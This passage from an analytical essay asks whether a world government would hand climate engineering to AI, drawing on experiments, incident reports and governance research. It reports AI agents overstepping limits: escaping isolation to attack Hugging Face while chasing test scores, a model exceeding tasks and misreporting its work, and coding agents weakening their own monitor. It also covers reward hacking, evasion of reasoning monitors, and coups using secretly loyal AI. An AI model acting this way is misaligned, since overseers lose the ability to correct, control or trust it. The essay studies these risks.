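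The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more modest formal role. In June 2025 its government announced that a National AI System would join the cabinet as a non-voting advisory member in January 2026. It had also set up an office to use AI in drafting and reviewing laws, which it expected to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. Ministers and rulers still approve the laws and are accountable for them. Their approval is a weaker check if they don't read the drafts carefully, and faster lawmaking may leave them little time to do so.

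| System | What it may decide | Who can intervene | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling AI | Equipment settings, within limits | Site operators, at any time | Google |
| Automatic grid protection | When to disconnect faulty equipment | Engineers beforehand, operators afterwards | The utility |
| AI advice in ERCOT's control room | Nothing | Operators, who make the decision | ERCOT |
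| Trading programs | When and how much to buy or sell | The firm and the exchange, often too late for a single trade | The firm |
| Diella | Public tenders, according to Rama's plan | The prime minister | The prime minister |
| The Emirates' National AI System | Nothing | The cabinet, which makes the decision | The cabinet |

### Shops with an AI manager

Experiments have given AI agents wider powers than most governments and utilities allow. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with the start-up Andon Labs, put its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending business in its San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid bankruptcy. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and set prices. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing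 a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it lost money, let Anthropic's employees talk it into steep discounts, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and an AI boss called Seymour Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent, giveaways halved, and the business became profitable. But the outlet also found deep flaws in the agents' autonomy during the trial. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked another of these vending agents into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt.

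Andon Labs then opened a real shop in San Francisco, with two human employees and a Claude-based agent called Luna as manager. Luna received 100,000 dollars and a corporate credit card. It chose the stock, interviewed job applicants, and hired painters by phone. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and left the shop short of staff at weekends. By then the shop had lost about 13,000 dollars. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn around 500 dollars a day to break even. The rent alone is about 250 dollars a day. In September 2026 the shop was still losing money.

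*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, and its people handle personnel matters. For example, Luna can cancel a shift, but people sort out the pay.

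A Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to another agent, Mona, has received more favorable coverage. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports success after only two weeks of trading, when novelty alone could have attracted the customers.

Running a shop is much easier than governing. The manager has one goal, sees its sales every day, and can correct a bad order the next day. Even so, a few office workers who wanted discounts quickly learned to exploit the vending agents. An AI that set the amount of planetary cooling would face governments and contractors with far more money and patience.

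### Groups of AI agents that share a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents could manage a commons, a shared resource that anybody can overuse. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit.

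The group can take 50 tonnes of fish a month forever, which is 10 tonnes each. If each of the five takes 12, they leave 40 tonnes, which grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Two other versions of the game apply the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times in each version. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53 percent), and most models never did. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33 percent.

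*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing game, with three runs for most models. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going in every run, while the smaller models' fisheries collapsed within two months. But the failing models could often cooperate when the problem was described differently, and even small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, yet lasted all 12 when its instructions pointed out what would happen if everyone took too much. Most of the failing models also succeeded at clearing rubbish from a shared house, a task with the same underlying mathematics.

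Larger models did better in both studies. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents that share an energy supply, cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

### Laws, dictators and kings

A world government would do more than ask its members to restrain themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the fishing agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them, and live under the ones that passed. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents, or expel a member. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round, for a total of 35. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every main condition.

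When the lake could sustainably supply 50 units, the right to make laws raised the share of runs in which everyone avoided starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. When the sustainable supply fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents, laws raised the share only from zero to 2.5 percent, or 1 run in 40.

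The agents often drafted laws to expel a member, then voted them down. Their votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. In a controlled test, a law passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, but 55 percent when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Showing the voters the full code did not close the gap. Anyone who wrote the previews for such a legislature would have a lot of power over its decisions.

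Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate under scarcity only to 15 percent, an increase that could have been chance. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5 percent, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs all five members stayed in the group. They passed laws to share the reserve, so they rarely had to argue about whom to expel. The nearest equivalent for a cooling programme would be a fund to compensate regions that lost rain.

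In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent a different kind of power. Four agents shared a pool of 120 dollars that doubled each round, up to the same limit. In one version, a "king" chose last and could take everything the other three had left. Adding a dominant agent cut survival by up to 87.3 percent compared with a game among equals.

Most of the kings took more than was in their own interest. An agent's score for a round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool. If the others leave 60 dollars, a king that takes it all scores 20 but ends the game, while a king that takes nothing scores 15 and the pool is full again for the next round. Taking everything makes sense only in the last round, which is when the kings in the surviving runs of GPT-4o and o3 took the most. GPT-4o's kingdoms survived all five runs and GPT-5's survived none,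 although groups of GPT-5 agents had always survived as equals and even under a "boss" with a limit on what it could take.

A planetary authority would resemble Rehm's dictator if it could only make rules, and Borah's king if it could also keep the benefits for itself. The results favour limits on the power to keep benefits, but they come from only five runs per model in each of Borah's games. None of the games had a population outside the group that could remove the ruler. The games also tested groups of AI agents, so the results can't show how well an AI would govern people.

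### AI leaders in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested how models behave when cooperation has already broken down. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They chose at the same time, and the action did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

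The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In 20 of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. The models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time only because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. In games against the other models, it lost every match without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. It rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline, but used them in every game that had one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, testing the model only without deadlines would have made it seem far more restrained than it was.

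Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler method with much more data. They put multiple-choice questions based on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

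The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models' advice on a nuclear strike depends on the language of the question. A government that asked such a model the same question twice might get different decisions.

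Small risks also add up over a long crisis. In Jensen and colleagues' results, the model that selected nuclear weapons most often did so in 1.9 percent of its answers on escalation. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions by the two leaders. If each decision independently carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. Payne's figure was 95 percent, so his scenarios probably made the models more aggressive than single questions do. Neither study measures what an AI would do with real weapons, and Payne notes that nobody proposes to let these models make nuclear decisions. Their most relevant finding for planetary engineering is that a model's restraint can depend on details its designers didn't think to test.

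### Why average capability isn't reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures their capability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and 80 percent of tasks that take about 3 hours.

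Higher standards shorten the tasks further. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. A curve of that kind through these two points is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^0.83)

where t is the length of the task in hours. It gives a 99 percent chance of success only for tasks of about four minutes, and a 99.9 percent chance for tasks of about 14 seconds. These last two figures are rough extrapolations, since METR's tests can't measure such rare failures well. They also describe a general-purpose agent working alone on varied tasks, mostly in software. A specialised controller with good checks could be far more dependable.

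A 99.9 percent daily success rate can be too low for a system that has to work every day. If a controller has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a serious failure each day, and the days are independent, its chance of avoiding one for a year is 0.999^365, or about 69 percent.

| Daily success rate | Chance of a year without failure | Chance of 50 years without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | Practically zero |
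| 99.9% | 69% | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 96% | 16% |
| 99.999% | 99.6% | 83% |
| 99.9999% | 99.96% | 98% |

The number of decisions matters as much as the error rate. An aerosol controller that sets one dose a year, with a 99.9 percent success rate, would have a 95 percent chance of getting every dose right for 50 years. A sunshade's 5,000 craft would each need steering every day. Even if steering succeeded 99.9999 percent of the time, one or two craft would fail each year, though losing them would do the shade little harm.

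Engineers can make a system more reliable than its parts by adding independent checks. If a check caught 99 of every 100 serious mistakes, a daily success rate of 99.9 percent would rise to 99.999 percent. Google's cooling system uses local controls to check the AI's instructions in this way. But the improvement depends on the check being independent, and an AI that reviews the work of a copy of itself may miss the same mistakes.

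Averages also do not show when failures occur. A controller might do well on every ordinary day but badly after a large eruption or during a war, because its training included few such events. A planetary system would most need to work at those times. Success rates on assigned tasks also do not measure unauthorised actions, which AI agents have taken in 2026.

### How close is this to running a planetary system?

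AI control of data-centre cooling is the closest precedent, but only for the mechanical part of planetary engineering. An AI that kept a sunshade's craft in position or divided an agreed dose among aircraft would do a similar job, with clear targets, fixed limits and people who could switch it off. This seems a realistic use of AI if someone builds the machinery. None of the real systems described here chooses a goal for people who disagree about it. In the experiments closest to that job, the agents were easy to manipulate, inconsistent, or sensitive to wording.

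Newer models may do better, since Piatti and colleagues' best model dates from 2024 and even Payne's were no longer the strongest available by late 2026. But a more capable model would still need its own record of reliability, which takes time to collect. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than one day in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years. For one day in a million, they need about 3 million days. A sunshade with 5,000 independent craft could collect 3 million craft-days in 20 months. An AI that set the temperature of the whole planet could be tested on only one planet, so almost all of its record would have to come from climate models.

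## Would a world government hand control to AI, and what are the dangers?

A government might put an AI with no long record of reliability in charge of the climate if it thought its own officials would do worse. Some advocates of computer-run government argue that officials would do worse, because modern societies already generate more information and need more decisions than people can handle.

### Does complexity force people to delegate?

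Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, argues that people fall back on mental shortcuts when a problem is too complex for them to think through, and that these shortcuts lead to systematic errors. The US tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages in 2022, and bills in Congress often approach a thousand, far more than a legislator can study closely. Hiring consultants doesn't help, in his view, because they have the same mental limits as the officials who hire them, and each new layer of bureaucracy makes the system harder to understand. He concludes that only machines whose capacity can grow with the problem could keep up.

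Atreides's proposal is more modest than that argument suggests. He wants AGI to analyse policies and advise governments, while people continue to make the decisions. His laboratory builds systems of this kind, so he has a stake in the matter. He also defines AGI as having consciousness and free will, which most definitions don't require.

One of his examples of governments failing to cope is the Colorado River. The states that share it agreed in 1922 to divide about 15 million acre-feet of water a year, and the river usually carries less. But Eric Kuhn and John Fleck showed in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that hydrologists had already produced lower estimates in the 1920s, and that officials preferred the higher ones because they made a deal easier. The negotiators would have ignored a cleverer adviser's estimate too.

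The Venus Project would give computers a much larger role. In *The Future and Beyond*, its founder, Fresco, says civilisation is already too complex to manage without computers, and compares managing a future society to the electronics that keep an advanced aircraft steady. The Venus Project's *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers?* describes machines that would survey the world's resources and reach fair decisions about them, which it calls "essentially the function of government". A critical encyclopedia article, *The Venus Project*, quotes the movement's answer to who would decide: "No one does." The article objects that computers can't tell people what to want. This objection also applies to Fresco's comparison, because electronics can keep an aircraft steady when everyone on board wants it to stay in the air, but someone still has to choose the destination.

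The case for delegating control to AI is much stronger for routine operations. If each of a sunshade's 5,000 craft needed one correction a minute, operators would have to approve 7.2 million commands a day. At ten seconds per command, this would take 2,500 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would soon stop reading the 2,880 commands each had to approve per shift.

People may also give up control of decisions that they have plenty of time to make. Suppose an AI picks the better of two aerosol doses 90 percent of the time, and a committee working independently picks it 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 decisions, they will disagree on about 26, and the AI will be right on about 18 of those. Unless the committee can recognise the eight that the AI gets wrong, it does best to accept the AI's choice every time, and its review then changes no decisions. Its members also have a personal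 reason to defer. An official who overrules the AI just before a drought will get the blame, while one who follows its advice can blame the software. An AI that only gives advice could therefore end up making the decisions, even if no law gives it that power.

### Can institutions refuse?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capable AI need not end up in charge. They distinguish what an AI can do from its power over its surroundings, and say that institutions choose how much power to grant. They expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, and people's work to consist increasingly of setting AI's tasks and checking the results. People can stay in control without approving every action, since they can limit an AI's access, monitor and audit it, and install automatic cut-offs.

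Governments have chosen to keep people in control even under intense pressure for speed. A nuclear missile can reach its target in about half an hour, which gives governments a strong reason to automate their response. Yet in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A planetary authority would face far less time pressure in setting its aerosol dose, which it could do once a year.

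Narayanan and Kapoor show that delegation isn't inevitable, but an institution can still hand over a great deal of control through small decisions that each look sensible. The committee in the example above gives up its influence by following the better adviser. To keep that influence, it would need knowledge or judgement that the AI lacks. It could, for instance, hear from farmers whose losses don't appear in the data, or send a proposal back when the AI's designers can't explain it.

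The philosopher John Danaher raises a different objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. He starts from an old argument that if some decisions are better than others, and experts are better at finding them, then experts should rule. Philosophers such as David Estlund answer that being right doesn't give anyone a right to rule, because people who must live under a decision are entitled to a procedure they could reasonably accept. Danaher argues that the same applies to algorithms. If nobody can follow how an algorithm reached a decision, the people affected can't take part in making that decision or challenge it properly, so it lacks legitimacy even if the results are good.

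Defenders of algorithms can reply that people already accept decisions they don't understand. Few patients could check the statistics behind a drug's approval, and few borrowers could reproduce a central bank's forecasts, but other experts can check both, and a court or a parliament can demand reasons. A farmer who lost her rain to an aerosol programme could leave the calculations to experts, but she would need to know why the authority had protected another region instead of hers, where she could appeal, and whom she could vote out.

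Simple controllers would pass that test more easily than complex ones. Kravitz and colleagues' rule for aerosols is a few equations that an outsider can run in a spreadsheet, whereas an outsider could learn little by inspecting a neural network with billions of parameters. A government could use a complicated AI to search for a good policy and then adopt a simple published rule that performs nearly as well. Danaher considered both resisting algocracy and accommodating it, for example by having people review the algorithms, and doubted that either would fully succeed.

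### Would people accept rule by AI?

Public attitudes depend heavily on the question. In 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain found that 25 percent of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later the centre asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI, and 51 percent of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of people in Britain and 60 percent in the United States were opposed.

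The jump from 25 to 51 percent probably reflects people's views of parliamentarians more than their views of AI, because the second question included the option of removing some parliamentarians. No one in either survey was asked to judge an AI that had governed them.

In an experiment, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge the European Union's decisions when politicians made them alone, when an AI made them alone, and when the two worked together. Participants rated decision-making by politicians alone as the most open to citizens. They rated politicians with AI about as highly as politicians without it on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to see an AI that decided alone as illegitimate. So a world government that presented its AI as an adviser would probably meet little resistance, even if its ministers had stopped disagreeing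 with the advice.

### Does unification make delegation safer?

Rivalry gives governments a reason to automate before they are ready. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to launch its missiles if an American attack killed its leaders. Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic, but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Rival climate programmes could face a milder version of this pressure if each government feared that a rival's AI would respond faster to an eruption or bargain better. A world government could test its AI for as long as it liked, because it would have no competitors.

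But rivals also watch each other. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening after Sweden asked about it. Rivals with their own equipment can also resist a faulty programme, or take over its work while the operators repair it.

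A world government could reduce the pressure to rush AI control systems into use, but it would lose the scrutiny that rivals give each other. Suppose two rivals rush, so that each one's system has a 2 percent chance a year of a serious hidden fault, and each misses one in ten of the other's faults. The chance of an undetected fault is then about 0.4 percent a year. A world government with one carefully tested system might have a 1 percent chance of a fault each year. If its own inspectors miss a quarter of faults, the chance of an undetected one is 0.25 percent, and unification makes the world safer. If they miss half, the chance is 0.5 percent, and the world would be safer with rivals.

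The result depends on how well a government can inspect itself. Inspectors who share a budget and a chain of command with the operators have less reason to find faults than a foreign rival does. A constitution could give them separate funding, their own satellites and protection from dismissal, which would recover part of the benefit of having foreign rivals. But if the government decided to silence them, they would have no other country to publish from.

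### A badly specified goal

An AI can do great harm by pursuing a goal that is a poor substitute for what people want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

An AI managing the planet's climate could cause harm by following its instructions, and not only when choosing a temperature target. Suppose an authority compensates farmers for lost crops and tells its AI to keep the payments low. One plan would cost farmers in a rich region 10 million dollars, and they would claim all of it. Another would cost farmers in a poor region 30 million dollars, but they could document only a fifth of their losses, so the authority would pay 6 million. The AI, working as designed, would pick the second plan,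 which triples the real harm but looks like an improvement in the authority's accounts.

People can correct a bad goal once they notice its effects, and an aerosol programme changes slowly enough to give them time. Separate bodies could also measure crops, hunger and rainfall, so that the AI couldn't do well by improving a single measure. These precautions would catch many errors, though they work worst for people whose losses nobody records. Modern AI models understand ordinary language, so they would probably recognise that the authority didn't mean to ruin poor farmers. That might not stop them from doing it, since in 2026 several models took actions that they had identified as outside their instructions.

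### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards off. Agents it had tried to isolate got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

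Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They joined the attack although they recognised that it was out of scope. They had also misunderstood the scoring, so by OpenAI's account the effort did nothing for their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the episode mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. The independent investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse most of the transcripts.

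The incident also shows how limited human attention is. OpenAI staff had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A world government that owned both companies would have lost that outside warning unless it had kept them independent of each other.

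On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this ability with staying within authorised limits, since an agent that keeps working despite obstacles may also disregard those limits.

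Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that newer models aren't automatically more restrained. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2 percent of the institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes continued after being told that unlisted targets were off limits. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, no real system was harmed, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

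In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had discovered only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) describes another, in which coding agents weakened an internal system that monitored them. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for it. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but better, in some, at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. That month California sued OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents of lost control, and the company gave four outside evaluators deep access to its models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

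These cases don't establish how often agents exceed their authority. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI giving the same warning about an earlier batch. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to pass a test, and neither account suggests that they wanted to rule. But an authority couldn't rely on instructions alone to keep an AI within a dose limit. A physical limit, such as the size of the aircraft's tanks, would be much harder to exceed.

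### Operators who forget how to operate

A physical limit doesn't specify what to do in an emergency. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging in December that its models must behave as intended in far more situations than it can test. Most plans assume that human operators will take over in the untested situations.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why human oversight of automated systems may fail. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. The operators then mostly watch a machine that seldom goes wrong, so they lose both their manual skill and their feel for how the system behaves. When it does go wrong, the problem is usually unfamiliar and hard, and the operators who must solve it are out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated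 systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at that altitude. They stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Skills can also fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after they began using AI in some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

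Aviation is also the best evidence that people can manage this problem. Flying became far safer over the decades in which cockpits became more automated, and airlines regularly send pilots to simulators to practise handling failures that most of them will never meet. An aerosol authority could train its staff on climate models in the same way, and run the programme by hand for one month a year. Staff would usually have months to relearn a skill, whereas the crew of Flight 447 had about four minutes. Scientific judgement would be harder to preserve, because after 40 years of automated control everyone who had ever chosen a dose unaided might have retired.

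### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand, and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

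Aerosol injection alone is not tightly coupled, because the particles take about a year to fall. A world government could make it tightly coupled by connecting it to other systems. Suppose one AI manages the aerosol layer, the power grid and the grain reserves, and a faulty satellite wrongly shows that the layer has thickened. The AI reduces the dose. It also burns more gas for electricity because it predicts less sunlight, and stops releasing grain because it predicts a poor harvest. Food prices jump within days, even though the aerosol layer hasn't changed.

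Perrow saw no good way to organise such systems, because unexpected interactions call for local operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and no organisation can have both. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed after studying air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work at high speed with few disasters. These organisations train constantly, duplicate important equipment, and let junior staff stop an operation that looks unsafe. They learned much of this from thousands of flights and earlier crashes, whereas a planetary authority would have to get most of its practice in simulations. It could also avoid much of the danger by keeping the climate controller separate from the other systems, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

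### One error, everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Otherwise unrelated airlines, hospitals and banks lost their systems on the same morning because they used the same product. Running copies of one AI in every ministry would create the same weakness. If the model had wrongly learned to treat a dangerous pattern of sea temperatures as harmless, the climate agency would miss the danger, and so would the auditors, the farm ministry and the insurers.

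Engineers usually respond by releasing updates in stages and by using different systems to check one another. Staged releases would have prevented most of the damage in 2024. Using different systems helps less than one would expect. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, which different programmers had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

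Even a partial overlap in the causes of failure matters. If three controllers fail independently, each 1 percent of the time, all three will fail together one time in a million. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same training data, all three will fail together at least one time in 200, which is 5,000 times as often.

### Losing influence gradually

The government could also stop serving people even if there is no accident. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have fewer ways to make them do so. This can happen without any AI seeking power. Companies and ministries each replace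 people because machines are cheaper or better, and changes in one area speed up changes in the others.

A government loses less from a strike when less of its revenue comes from taxes on wages. If those taxes supply half of its revenue, a strike by half the workers costs it a quarter of its income. If AI-run companies supply nearly all of the revenue and taxes on wages only 4 percent, the same strike costs it 2 percent, and the government can wait it out. Under a world government, the strikers would also have no other state to move to.

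People can have political power without economic bargaining power. Pensioners do little paid work and could not mount an effective strike, yet they have considerable power in most democracies because they vote. Norway's government draws large revenues from oil and gas, which it could collect without the consent of most voters, yet the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, whereas several monarchies that grew rich on oil before they had strong parliaments still lack them. If the comparison holds, people should secure their rights before machines supply most of the revenue, since they will have less bargaining power afterwards.

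AI could also help people notice that they were losing influence. A citizen with a trustworthy AI adviser could understand a climate budget that no layperson can read today. It is hard to say whether such help would outweigh the loss of economic leverage, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a chain of plausible steps whose strength nobody has measured.

### Seizing power through the AI

People could lose control gradually, or a small group could take it by force. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) start from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where their opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed in three days.

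Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 percent. If obedient machines replace 18 of them, it rises to 64 percent. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent, but replacing them with obedient machines would still raise the chance that every order is obeyed.

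Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a secret loyalty that emerges only during a crisis. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. MacAskill describes the same danger in his account of an AGI project that becomes a government.

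Planetary engineering would give the plotters an extra weapon. If they commanded the only aerosol fleet, they could threaten to ground it and let the warming return. Grounding the fleet would also harm their own supporters and take months to have much effect, so other states could defy the threat if they had their own aircraft. They would not have that option if the world government had abolished national fleets.

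The same technology could make coups harder. Governments could require military and administrative AI to refuse illegal orders, split control of it among several branches, and have outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties. A machine can't be bribed or frightened by threats to its family, so a well-built one might defend a constitution better than a human officer would. This is a serious argument, but such an AI would have to disobey its commanders when it judged them to be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face overrode their limits for much worse reasons. Engineers would have to build systems that reliably refuse illegal orders but never override their limits for reasons like those, and inspectors would have to be able to tell whether they had succeeded before a crisis came.

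### Lock-in

Dictatorships can end when the ruler dies and his heirs quarrel, officials stop carrying out orders, soldiers join the protesters, or a foreign power intervenes. Caplan worried that a world government would remove the threat of foreign intervention. AI could remove most of the other threats. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals exactly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. An AI that held a perfect copy of a ruler's goals, and checked its other copies for changes, could avoid the reinterpretation that human successors might introduce.

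Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of falling greatly affect how long it lasts. If a dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AI guards, administrators and informers cut that risk to 0.01 percent, it has an even chance of lasting almost 7,000 years.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The rulers would first have to gain control of the whole world, agree among themselves on what to preserve, and build an AI that stayed loyal through every later upgrade. The models of 2026 did not stay within their instructions for a week, so a dictator would be taking a considerable risk by relying on similar ones. The danger grows as alignment improves, because an AI that faithfully serves whoever commands it would also serve a tyrant.

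Some lasting commitments are desirable. Most people would want a ban on slavery to last forever, and a cooling programme needs rules that no single election can overturn. A world government could keep those rules and still let later generations replace their rulers. For example, it could require human officials to renew the AI's authority every few years and human soldiers to guard its data centres. These requirements would cost money and slow the government down. They would also have to begin while the rulers still needed people's cooperation, since later the rulers could repeal them without asking anyone.

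## Could the work be done without a world government?

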